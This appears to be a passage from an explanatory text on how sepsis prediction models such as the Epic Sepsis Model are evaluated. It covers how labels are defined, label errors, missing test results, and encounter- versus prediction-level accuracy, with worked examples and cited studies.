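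A computable definition is a rule that a database query can apply to time-stamped data. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) sets out the rule behind the Adult Sepsis Event, the CDC's definition for tracking sepsis. A patient must have a blood culture and at least four days of new antibiotics, starting within two days of the culture. The patient must also have a sign of organ failure in the same period, such as a new ventilator, a doubling of creatinine (a marker of kidney function) or a raised lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen). The four-day minimum excludes patients whose doctors started antibiotics as a precaution and stopped when the culture results came back. Patients who die sooner can qualify with fewer days of antibiotics.

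Researchers usually judge both kinds of label against chart review, in which clinicians read the full record, including the notes. Rhee and colleagues had physicians review 510 hospital stays without knowing each stay's codes or whether the rule had flagged it. Mellhammar, Wollter and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, did the same for 997 patients in southern Sweden.

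| Label, compared with chart review | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical rule (Rhee and colleagues) | 70% | 70% |
| Explicit codes (Rhee and colleagues) | 32% | 75% |
| Explicit or implicit codes (Rhee and colleagues) | 66% | 31% |
| Explicit codes (Mellhammar and colleagues) | 25% | 84% |

The accuracy of codes varies widely between studies. *Validity of administrative data in recording sepsis*, a 2015 review of 38 code-based definitions, found sensitivities from 5.9% to 82.3% and positive predictive values from 5.6% to 100%.

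Codes also tend to identify the sickest patients. In *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* (2023), 42% of patients with a code for severe sepsis died in hospital, compared with 28% of those whom chart reviewers identified. Very sick patients may be easier for a model to rank, so a label based on codes can overstate the model's accuracy. Dutta and colleagues cite two earlier tests of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model. Cull and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.83 using codes, and Wong, Otles and colleagues found 0.63 using a clinical definition. The two tests also had different patients, so the label may explain only part of the gap.

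Coding habits change over time as well. Between 2009 and 2014, the rate of explicitly coded sepsis in the hospitals that Rhee and colleagues studied rose by 10.3% a year, while the rate based on clinical criteria was stable. A hospital that checked alerts from the same sepsis model against codes in both years could have seen the PPV rise with no change in the model or the patients.

### One model scored against three definitions

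Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham and evaluated it against three computable definitions of sepsis. The model's version and settings did not change during the test, and only the label differed between the three sets of results. Each visit counted once, by its highest score before time zero (the start of sepsis under that definition), or before discharge if there was no sepsis.

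The hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research. It requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades organ failure. Dutta and colleagues set time zero for Sepsis-3 at the first culture or antibiotic. SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting, requires organ failure and at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast heart rate. The Adult Sepsis Event requires a culture, antibiotics and organ failure.

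| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, of 198,494 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| PPV at the balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median lead time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The area under the precision-recall curve summarises the PPV (also called precision) across all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing would give an area equal to the incidence. The balanced threshold is the one that best balances sensitivity and specificity, and lead time is the gap between the score reaching that threshold and time zero. For Sepsis-3, the median lead time was 3.4 hours, and a quarter of lead times were under 0.9 hours. Time zero under Sepsis-3 is also the moment when a clinician took a culture or gave an antibiotic, so these lead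 times measure the warning before staff acted, which may be well after the patient became ill.

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, yet its alerts were right more often under Sepsis-3. The formula for PPV explains this when it is written in odds:

odds of sepsis after an alert = odds before the alert × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

Under Sepsis-3, the alert flagged 82.4% of sepsis cases and 19.3% of other visits, so an alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by 4.3. The multipliers implied by the published PPVs were about 6.0 for SEP-1 and 3.1 for the Adult Sepsis Event, which ranks the three definitions in the same order as their AUROCs. But sepsis was about 2.5 times as common under Sepsis-3 as under SEP-1, with odds before any alert of 0.030 and 0.012. SEP-1 therefore had a lower PPV despite its larger multiplier. The odds after an alert were 0.073 under SEP-1, a PPV of 6.8%,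 and 0.129 under Sepsis-3, a PPV of 11.4%.

The area under the precision-recall curve depends on incidence in the same way. The value of 0.16 for SEP-1 is about 13 times what random guessing would give, and the value of 0.24 for Sepsis-3 is about 8 times.

SEP-1 cases were probably easier to rank because the definition relies on signs that the model receives as inputs, such as heart rate and laboratory results. The other two definitions also depend on whether a doctor ordered a culture or antibiotics. The choice of definition also changes the case mix. Among patients sent home from the emergency department, there were 374 cases under Sepsis-3, 44 under SEP-1 and only 6 under the Adult Sepsis Event, since few people who go home have had four days of antibiotics in hospital. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 for Sepsis-3, 0.84 for SEP-1 and 0.69 for the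 Adult Sepsis Event.

The choice among the three sepsis definitions depends on the hospital's purpose. Dutta and colleagues note that Sepsis-3 tends to include more patients who turn out not to have an infection, and that the Adult Sepsis Event is stricter because it was meant for surveillance. A hospital that wants early treatment of anyone who might have sepsis has reason to prefer Sepsis-3. If a hospital will be judged on its SEP-1 figures, it needs to know how the alerts perform under the SEP-1 definition.

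Even a single definition can be applied in different ways. Sepsis-3, for example, does not specify when sepsis begins. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) compared three readings of the onset: the moment of organ failure, the moment when doctors suspected infection, and whichever came first. In one intensive care database, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 867 to 2,178 depending on the reading. Cohen and colleagues trained three types of model under each reading. The weakest model under the suspicion-of-infection reading had an AUROC of 0.844, higher than the 0.829 of the strongest model under the whichever-came-first reading. Much of the gap came from a rule that excluded patients who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, because an earlier onset places more patients in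 that window. When Cohen and colleagues applied the strictest version of this exclusion to all three readings, the gaps between them shrank.

### How label errors distort measured accuracy

Suppose 300 of 10,000 visits truly involve sepsis. A label correctly marks 80% of them and wrongly marks 1% of the other 9,700. A perfect model flags exactly the 300 true cases.

| | Label says sepsis | Label says no sepsis | All visits |
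|---|---|---|---|
| True sepsis, flagged by the model | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| No sepsis, not flagged | 97 | 9,603 | 9,700 |
| All visits | 337 | 9,663 | 10,000 |

Measured against this label, the perfect model appears to have a sensitivity of 71% (240 of 337 cases) and a PPV of 80% (240 of 300). Although the error rate is only 1%, it applies to so many healthy patients that it produces 29% of the label's cases.

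When a perfect model is scored against an imperfect label, its apparent sensitivity equals the label's PPV, and its apparent PPV equals the label's sensitivity. The label errors found in the chart reviews above therefore limit the performance a study could measure. A perfect sepsis model scored against the explicit codes that Rhee and colleagues checked would have an apparent PPV of only 32%, which is the sensitivity of those codes.

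Label errors can make an imperfect model look worse or better than it is. The alert from the first section flags 180 of the 300 true cases (60%) and 970 other visits, for a PPV of 16%. If the label's errors are independent of the model's, about 154 of the 1,150 flagged visits carry a sepsis label, so the apparent sensitivity falls to 46% and the apparent PPV to 13%.

But the label's mistakes and the model's may coincide. Rhee and colleagues found 57 false positives among the stays their rule flagged. Most were patients whose doctors had suspected an infection that reviewers later ruled out, or whose organ failure was too mild to count. Such patients look ill, and a sepsis model will tend to score them highly. In the extreme case, the model flags all 97 patients wrongly labelled as having sepsis and misses all 60 cases that the label misses. The apparent sensitivity is then 277 out of 337,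 or 82%, and the apparent PPV is 24%. The same alert, with a true sensitivity of 60%, could therefore have an apparent sensitivity anywhere from below 46% to 82%, depending on which patients are mislabelled.

### Checking the label against a sample of charts

Researchers can measure a label's errors by reviewing a sample of charts, but they need to plan the sample. Dutta and colleagues confirmed their queries and definitions by reviewing 35 randomly chosen records. If they drew these from all visits, only about one would have involved Sepsis-3 sepsis. A sample like that is enough to catch a broken query, but it has too few cases to estimate what share of true cases the label finds.

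Reviewers can learn more from the same number of charts by stratifying the sample. Mellhammar and colleagues divided patients into six groups by their discharge codes, reviewed many more charts from the groups likely to contain sepsis, and weighted each chart by the size of its group. They estimated that 4.1% of hospital patients had sepsis, compared with 1.0% when they used explicit sepsis codes.

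The weights make the sensitivity estimate depend heavily on a few charts. Suppose a label marks 1,000 of 100,000 visits. Reviewers read 100 of the marked charts and confirm 70, so the label has found about 700 true cases. They also read 100 of the 99,000 unmarked charts. If they find one missed case, it represents 990 missed cases, and the label's estimated sensitivity is 700 out of 1,690, or 41%. With two missed cases the estimate is 26%, and with none it is 100%. For the same reason, the 70% sensitivity that Rhee and colleagues reported has a confidence interval from 53% to 92%, even with 510 charts. Reading more of the unmarked charts, especially those with signs of infection, narrows the interval most.

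Chart review is also an imperfect standard. When Rhee and colleagues accepted any infection that doctors had suspected, instead of only those that reviewers agreed were present, the rule's PPV rose from 70% to 88%. Most of the 13 patients the rule missed had low oxygen but did not need a ventilator, and none of the 13 died, so a hospital might care less about these misses than the 70% figure suggests. *The future of healthcare-associated infection surveillance* (2025) reports that an automated version of Sepsis-3 in Sweden reached 89% sensitivity and 88% PPV, so computable labels can be considerably better than the CDC's.

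Albu and colleagues note that a hospital rechecking a model a year after installation would need the same experts to review charts by the same procedure, which is rarely feasible.

### Why a missing result carries information

Labels and inputs both depend on which tests staff order. Rhee and colleagues treated missing laboratory results as normal, reasoning that doctors had probably seen no need to order the tests. With this approach, more testing finds more sepsis. The incidence of sepsis rose by 3.5% a year when their rule included lactate but was flat when it did not. They attribute the difference to doctors ordering more lactate tests.

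A doctor who orders a lactate test is usually worried about the patient. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026), a companion to the kidney failure work described earlier, examined 11,362 intensive care stays. Staff measured lactate in the first 24 hours in 50.6% of them. Of the patients tested, 18.4% died in hospital, compared with 10.3% of the others. Having a lactate result was a sign of higher risk, even without knowing its value.

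Statisticians distinguish three situations:

- **Missing completely at random:** the gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when a laboratory drops a tube.
- **Missing at random:** the gap may depend on the patient, but only through facts in the record. This would hold if doctors ordered lactate strictly according to recorded blood pressure.
- **Missing not at random:** the gap depends on the missing value itself or on something nobody recorded, such as a nurse's impression that the patient looked grey.

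For prediction, it also matters whether missingness is informative, meaning that it helps predict the outcome beyond what the recorded values do. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts severe brain injury after an accident partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to tell staff. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the injury, and 60 of them cannot answer, compared with 90 of the other 900. The risk of injury is then 40% among the 150 who cannot answer and under 5% among those who can. A model that ignores the gap gives everyone who could not answer the average risk of 10%.

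### What each way of handling gaps assumes

**Median imputation** replaces each missing test result with the median of the measured ones, as Hong and colleagues did at Duke within groups of the same race and sex. It hides differences among untested patients and, when used with a finished model, assumes they are typical. The method is less crude when researchers fill the gaps before fitting the model. Catoire and colleagues cite proofs that such a model can approach the best possible prediction as the data grow, whatever caused the gaps, because a flexible model can learn that an unusually common value marks untested patients. PREVENT cannot learn this because its weights are fixed and its developers fitted them to patients with complete required values.

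**Multiple imputation** predicts each missing value several times from the patient's other data, with random variation. Researchers analyse each completed dataset and combine the results. This preserves the spread of values and the uncertainty about them. But the standard method assumes that values are missing at random, meaning that untested patients resemble tested patients with the same recorded data. Catoire and colleagues point out that hospitals generally cannot run it for a single new patient when making a prediction, so a study that relies on it may be testing a method that doctors could not use.

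**Native handling** leaves missing values unfilled. In a typical gradient-boosted tree model, each split sends patients with a missing value down whichever branch gave better predictions during training, so the model can use the fact that a value is missing to make predictions. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model handled missing values natively at Mass General Brigham, except that a blank entry for oxygen delivery counted as room air. A similar approach adds a yes-or-no input for whether each value is missing.

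Both of these assume that staff will keep ordering tests for the same reasons as before. If a hospital started measuring lactate in every emergency patient, having a result would no longer suggest that staff were worried, and a model trained on data from before the change could overestimate risk. The alerts might also change who gets tested. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) gives this warning even though an indicator for missing values generally did best on ranking, calibration and speed in its comparison. Its models predicted bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes into large veins) throughout a hospital stay.

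*Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) combined several measurements into one score of overall strain on the body, and the method of handling missing measurements made little difference to predictions from that score. The method might matter more if each measurement entered the model separately.

### When untested patients differ from tested ones

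Delord shows exactly what goes wrong when researchers take a model fitted to tested patients and impute the missing test for everyone else. Let x stand for the routine data that nearly every patient has, and z for the lactate value. Imputation gives an untested patient the range of lactate values seen in tested patients with the same x, and the model's predictions are averaged over that range:

Σ P(death | x, z, tested) × P(z | x, tested) = P(death | x, tested)

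Summing over all values of z removes lactate, so an untested patient is assigned the average risk of tested patients with the same routine data. If untested patients actually have a lower risk, the prediction is too high by the difference, and the error is hidden because the dataset looks complete.

In the intensive care data, a model using only routine data, fitted to patients who had a lactate test, predicted that 12.3% of untested patients would die. The actual figure was 10.3%, so the model overestimated mortality by 1.95 percentage points (confidence interval 0.75 to 3.17). The fuller model, with lactate imputed, overestimated it by 2.00 points. Routine data accounted for most of the difference in death rates between the two groups, but doctors had also used information outside the model when deciding whom to test. For example, patients on ventilators were more likely to have a lactate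 test even after allowing for the routine data.

This bias does not arise if doctors choose whom to test using only the model's own inputs, however strictly they select. In simulations, such selection produced almost no error, but selection on other signs of illness produced errors of up to about five points for a yes-or-no outcome and up to 8.7 points for the risk of an event within five years. Researchers can check for the problem without knowing the missing values by fitting the routine-data model to tested patients, applying it to untested ones and comparing predicted with observed deaths. Delord recommends recalibrating separately in tested and untested patients, because a single correction cannot fix errors that differ between the groups.

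For PREVENT, the error is probably in the opposite direction. Untested patients in intensive care were healthier, but a person in general practice without a cholesterol result may be someone who cannot easily get to a doctor. Harris and colleagues cite a national study of low-income adults in states that had not expanded Medicaid, in which 72.6% of uninsured people received recommended cholesterol checks, compared with 93.7% of insured people. In their own health system, more than 90% of adults with recorded stimulant use had no cholesterol result. They argue that PREVENT underestimates risk most in the groups with the largest gaps, including uninsured, Medicaid and Black patients, so they doubt that imputation can correct the underestimate.

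The pattern fits their explanation but does not prove it. Imputation could in principle work if it included insurance and neighbourhood, and if these accounted for all the difference between tested and untested patients. This cannot be checked directly because the true values are unknown, though Delord's check could show whether untested patients have more events than predicted. Harris and colleagues suggest that a model without laboratory inputs could use the absence of a test as a predictor. They accept that it would underestimate risk in some people with undiagnosed high cholesterol or kidney disease.

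### Events outside the network

A hospital's records usually cover only the care given within its network. If a patient has a heart attack on holiday, or an ambulance takes them to a hospital outside the network, their usual hospital may have no record of it. A study using that hospital's records then mislabels the patient as having had no event, and reviewing the hospital's charts may not reveal the error.

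Missing outcome events mainly distort calibration. Suppose a model predicts 60 heart attacks and strokes among 1,000 patients and 80 occur, but other hospitals treat 20 of them, so the record shows only 60. The model then looks perfectly calibrated, although the true rate is a third higher than it predicts. Refitting the model to these records would make it reproduce the undercount. The C-index is affected much less if the missing events are a random sample, because the 20 mislabelled patients are among 940 who appear event-free. It can rise or fall if the missing events are mainly in, say, younger patients or those who live far away.

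Missed events may also have affected the PREVENT equations themselves. Harris and colleagues report that more than 90% of the patients used to develop the equations came from the Optum Data Warehouse, a collection of billing and health records in which heart attacks and strokes may be under-reported, particularly for disadvantaged groups. If so, the equations set baseline risk too low for those groups, and complete laboratory results would not correct it. A validation in records with the same gaps could miss the error.

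Sepsis studies lose fewer events this way because the period of interest is a single visit, but they can still lose some. Some of the Mass General Brigham visits that appeared to end in the emergency department may have been transfers to another hospital, where staff could have diagnosed sepsis later. Deaths are easier to lose because some patients die after discharge. Rhee and colleagues found that deaths in hospital among sepsis patients fell by 3.3% a year from 2009 to 2014, but discharges to hospice rose by 6.3% a year, and the combined rate did not change significantly. A model that predicted death in hospital would have seemed to overestimate risk more each year, partly because more patients were dying elsewhere.

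Linking hospital records to insurance claims and death registers recovers many events that the hospital records miss, though claims have the problems of billing codes and leave out the uninsured. Researchers can also end each patient's follow-up at the last recorded contact, so that years without records are not counted as years without events. This assumes that people who stop coming have the same risk as similar people who keep coming. The last contact must also be defined in the same way for patients with and without an event, because an event such as a heart attack creates a contact that a healthy patient would not have.

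## Scoring models that predict again and again

With PREVENT, each patient has one prediction and one outcome, but the Epic Sepsis Model scores a patient 96 times a day. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the median number of scores per visit ranged from 11 to 93. To calculate an AUROC, researchers need a list of scores, each marked as a case or a non-case, and they can make that list in more than one way.

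### Two patients, two accuracy figures

Encounter-level evaluation, which some studies call patient-level, keeps one score per visit, usually the highest before sepsis or departure. The Mass General Brigham tables above use this method. Prediction-level evaluation keeps every score up to sepsis or departure. Researchers choose a time horizon, such as eight hours, and mark a score as a case if sepsis begins within that time after the score.

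In an invented example, the model scores two patients every two hours. Patient A develops sepsis 13 hours after arriving. Patient B never develops it and goes home at hour 13. The hospital sends an alert when a score is 25 or more.

| Hours after arrival | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 30 | 12 | 11 | 15 | 20 | 40 |
| Patient B | 28 | 35 | 18 | 10 | 5 | 4 |

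The encounter-level calculation uses each patient's highest score, 40 for A and 35 for B. A, who had sepsis, scored higher than B in the only pair, so the AUROC is 1. Both patients reached the threshold of 25 but only one had sepsis, so the PPV is 50%.

The prediction-level calculation, with an eight-hour horizon, takes three steps:

1. Mark A's scores at hours 6, 8, 10 and 12 as cases, because sepsis began within eight hours of each. A's first two scores and all six of B's are non-cases.
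2. Compare each of the four cases with each of the eight non-cases. The case has the higher score in 20 of the 32 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.63.
3. Count the alerts. Four scores reached 25, and sepsis followed within eight hours of only one, so the PPV is 25%.

Encounter-level evaluation tests whether the model ranks A above B. Prediction-level evaluation also tests whether A's score was high at the right time, so A's score of 30 at hour 2 counts against the model.

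The method determines how that early alert counts. At the prediction level, it is a false alarm because sepsis was 11 hours away. An encounter-level study that uses all of A's scores before sepsis counts it as a correct alert with 11 hours' warning. If the study uses only scores from the last eight hours before sepsis, it excludes the alert.

### The Tufts comparison

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to the same patients in their preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. It covers 31,951 hospitalisations, including emergency visits, at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston between August and October 2024. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of them (3.3%). Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model ran in silent mode, without local fine-tuning, and the alert threshold was 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

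The patient-level analysis used each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. The prediction-level analysis started two hours after admission and, every hour, compared each patient's highest score from the previous two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight. It calculated the accuracy for each hour and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more observations.

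| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | about 4% |
| False alerts for each true alert | 6 | 24 |

At the patient level, sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 87.6%. The AUROC was lower in patients over 69, at 0.75, and a third of those without sepsis in that age group triggered an alert.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after staff dismiss one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by muting for eight hours after every alert, the prediction-level AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, cause the correct alerts that would have followed to be muted. The timing fits this explanation, since 13.6% of predictions reached the threshold in the first two hours, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later on, and 72% of sepsis cases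 began within 12 hours. Muting therefore often covered the hours when most sepsis cases began.

The figure may also be low because muting removes recently flagged patients from the comparison. Everyone left would then have had low scores for hours, and patients with similar risks are hard to rank. In that case, 0.53 measures how well the model ranks patients without a recent alert, and it is little help in judging the alerts that staff received.

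### Why a case's score depends on hindsight

Researchers can find the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis only if they know when sepsis began, which nobody on the ward knew at the time. Tuttle and colleagues call the result a case–control asymmetry, in which sensitivity describes an eight-hour window and specificity describes an entire stay. Each figure makes sense by itself, but an AUROC that combines them doesn't correspond to any decision a clinician makes.

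They argue that this inflates accuracy in two ways. The method discards false alerts that sepsis patients triggered before the window, like A's at hour 2. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger a false alert, because their median stay was only 4.7 hours.

The second effect can work in the opposite direction, since the highest of 100 scores tends to be higher than the highest of ten, even if the scores vary only by chance. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, tested a sepsis model on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. Patients without sepsis tended to have more scores than septic patients had before onset. To equalize observation times, the researchers paired each patient without sepsis with a septic patient and cut off the non-septic patient's record at the hour when the septic patient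 developed sepsis. This raised the encounter-level AUROC by 0.08. Encounter-level evaluation had made the model look worse before the matching, so researchers can't assume that it always makes a model look better.

Do and colleagues also tried a fixed-horizon evaluation, which uses only the score exactly six hours before onset. This method depends even more on hindsight. It gave an AUROC of 0.61 without matching, compared with 0.67 for a prediction-level evaluation with a six-hour horizon.

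### Why other hospitals' figures are higher than 0.62

At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found a prediction-level AUROC of 0.84 with the same eight-hour horizon. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour horizon. In each of these health systems, the AUROC was 0.03 to 0.07 lower per prediction than per visit, compared with 0.24 lower at Tufts. Several differences between the studies might explain why the drop was larger at Tufts.

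**Time horizon** is the easiest to rule out. When Wong and colleagues lengthened it from four to 12 hours, the AUROC at each site changed by no more than about 0.02. Mass General Brigham and Tufts used the same horizon.

**Local fine-tuning.** The other five health systems had all fine-tuned the model on their own patients, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that doing the same would have improved their results. But the untuned model's encounter-level AUROC of 0.86 is within the range of 0.82 to 0.92 that the tuned versions achieved at the four systems. Fine-tuning could explain the gap only if it improves the timing of scores much more than the ranking of visits. No study has compared the tuned and untuned models on the same patients at the prediction level.

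All three studies used a form of Sepsis-3 as the outcome label, but Tufts measured organ failure by a rise in qSOFA, a short bedside score based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness, instead of the full SOFA score. The label affects prediction-level results. At Mass General Brigham, the eight-hour AUROC was 0.84 for Sepsis-3, 0.86 for SEP-1, and lower for the Adult Sepsis Event. Differences of that size would not close the gap, although nobody has tested the Tufts label elsewhere.

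Tufts compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. Many studies instead pool the scores from all hours, which can make ranking much easier. Suppose that at hour 3 one patient is about to develop sepsis and ten others are not, and the first patient scores higher than six of the ten. The AUROC for that hour is 0.6. Now add 90 scores from patients on their third day in hospital, all lower than the sepsis patient's and none followed by sepsis. The pooled AUROC is 0.96, because the sepsis patient's score is higher in 96 of 100 pairs, but the model is no better at ranking the patients at hour 3.

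The Tufts average also gives considerable weight to late hours. A quarter of patients without sepsis stayed for more than 30 hours, but only 28% of sepsis cases began after hour 12, so the AUROCs for late hours depend on few cases. Pooling gives more weight to longer stays, because a patient who stays for ten days contributes 960 scores and one who leaves after five hours contributes 20. Do and colleagues corrected for this by giving less weight to each score from a longer stay.

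Wong and colleagues discarded first-hour scores from patients without a blood count. Tuttle and colleagues don't describe doing this, and their first prediction for each patient uses the highest score from the first two hours.

Tufts could test most of these explanations on the scores it already has by pooling the hours, changing the label and dropping the first-hour scores. Testing fine-tuning would take more work, because it would mean refitting the model on earlier Tufts patients and running both versions on the same visits. Without these tests, we can only guess how much each difference contributes. Weighting by hour seems the most likely explanation, since it changes which patients the AUROC compares.

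The studies agree much more closely on false alerts. The prediction-level PPV was about 4% at Tufts and 3% to 5% at the four systems with a 12-hour horizon. Whichever AUROC is more accurate, a hospital can expect more than 20 scores above the threshold for each one soon followed by sepsis.

### Predictions made after clinicians have acted

Another timing problem remains even with the right unit. A patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis only after certain results and treatments are in the record, and by then a doctor has often already suspected it. A high score after the doctor has ordered antibiotics counts as a correct prediction but gives the doctor no new information.

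Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from such scores. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each patient they found the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They then calculated encounter-level accuracy three times, dropping more of the later scores each time.

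| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Version 1 uses antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent skill may have come from doctors' own suspicions, a problem called label leakage. Kamran and colleagues tested this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall from 0.62 to 0.47 for version 1. Much of version 1's fall therefore probably reflects how little the record contains early in a stay, and leakage may explain the rest.

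An AUROC below 0.5 means that patients who later developed sepsis tended to have lower peak scores than those who didn't. This may be because the sepsis patients were observed for less time. They met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, and their first orders usually came even earlier. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, so they had far more time to reach a high score.

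Epic responded, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that several organisations had studied the model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published positive effects on patient outcomes. An accuracy analysis cannot confirm or refute this claim about benefit.

Dutta and colleagues applied the same filter to version 2 at Mass General Brigham. Dropping scores that came after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event, and lowered it only slightly for SEP-1. They conclude that version 2 does not lose accuracy before clinicians recognise sepsis. For Sepsis-3 this is weaker evidence than it seems, because their label already sets the start of sepsis at the first culture or antibiotic, so the evaluation had excluded nearly all the scores that the filter was meant to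 remove.

The lactate filter is more informative because lactate isn't part of that starting point. Keeping only the scores before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75 but raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.24 to 0.38. That area rises with incidence, so the filter probably left a sicker and more uniform group, in which case some of the fall in AUROC would come from case mix.

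Wong and colleagues reanalyzed the same patients, changing only the time at which sepsis was considered to start. If a doctor had ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture before a patient met the sepsis criteria, they moved the start back to the first of those orders. The range of encounter-level AUROCs across the four systems fell from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. This is the best evidence that version 2 can rank patients before doctors act, which version 1 could not do at Michigan. But clinicians at these hospitals were receiving version 2's alerts, and some may have placed an order because of one. The order would then count as the clinician's own recognition of sepsis, and the alert as a successful earlier prediction.

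### How much warning an alert gives

Among the 62% of sepsis patients at Tufts who had an alert beforehand, the median lead time was 2 hours, and the middle half of lead times ran from 45 minutes to 5 hours. This median makes the alert look better than it was because it leaves out the 38% of patients who got no warning.

Studies that measure lead time from the first score above the threshold, however early, can report long lead times that mean little. A quarter of lead times exceeded 22 hours at Mass General Brigham and 81 hours at one of the four systems. A nurse who examines a patient three days before sepsis begins will probably find nothing to treat, and the infection may not have started.

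The other end of the interval, the official onset of sepsis, is also uncertain because it can come long after doctors would start treatment. In one survey, *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The real gap may be smaller, because clinicians can give a written case more attention than a patient on a busy ward. Even so, an alert four hours before the official onset could reach a doctor who would already have started treatment.

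The lead over the clinician's first action is therefore a better measure. For version 1, this lead was often negative. Clinicians had acted a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached its higher, more accurate thresholds, according to TechTarget's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness*. Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023), in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, studied 60,507 admissions and found that version 1 also took longer to turn positive than two older scores that hospitals calculate from routine measurements. For version 2, Wong and colleagues found a median lead of 1.4 to 7.1 hours over clinicians among the patients the model correctly flagged.

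### Alerts per true case

The number of alerts staff must answer to find one case is 1 divided by the PPV. It depends heavily on how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to count as correct. Wong and colleagues varied only this time horizon and kept each site's threshold fixed.

| Sepsis must begin | AUROC | Alerts per true case |
|---|---|---|
| Within 4 hours | 0.75–0.86 | 24–69 |
| Within 12 hours | 0.75–0.85 | 21–35 |
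| At any time in the stay | 0.72–0.83 | 4–8 |

A longer horizon makes more alerts correct because sepsis has more time to occur. It also lowers the AUROC, because many of the scores that now count as cases come from patients who were not yet ill when they were scored. Changing the horizon can therefore make a model look better or worse on either measure, even though its scores stay the same.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), the earlier Michigan test of version 1, shows the same contrast. If the hospital alerted staff once per patient, they would need to evaluate 15 patients to find one with sepsis at some point in the stay. If staff responded to every alert, they would need 109 evaluations to find one patient with sepsis within four hours, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

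If a model scores a patient every 15 minutes and the score stays high for ten hours, a prediction-level count records 40 alarms, but a hospital would not page a nurse for each one. Silencing repeat alarms for a set time brings the count closer to what staff experience. In Berlin, Do and colleagues set their model to catch 80% of the hours before sepsis. It then produced 0.55 alarms an hour for each patient without sepsis, or about 13 a day. Silencing each patient's alarms for four hours after an alarm cut this to 0.14 an hour, or a little over three a day, which would still mean about 40 false alarms a day in a 12-bed unit.

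Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and also found far fewer alerts, but the PPV remained low. Silencing can also block useful alerts. In the example above, if patient A had first crossed the threshold at hour 4.5 instead of hour 2, an eight-hour silence would have lasted until hour 12.5 and blocked the alert at hour 12, the only one shortly before sepsis.

### Matching the measure to the decision

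If a hospital wants a watch list of patients for a sepsis team to follow throughout their stay, the encounter-level PPV is appropriate because an early flag is still useful days later. Wong and colleagues suggest this use for the whole-stay figures of four to eight alerts per case. The encounter-level AUROC can also help compare two models on the same visits, as long as the observation times are comparable.

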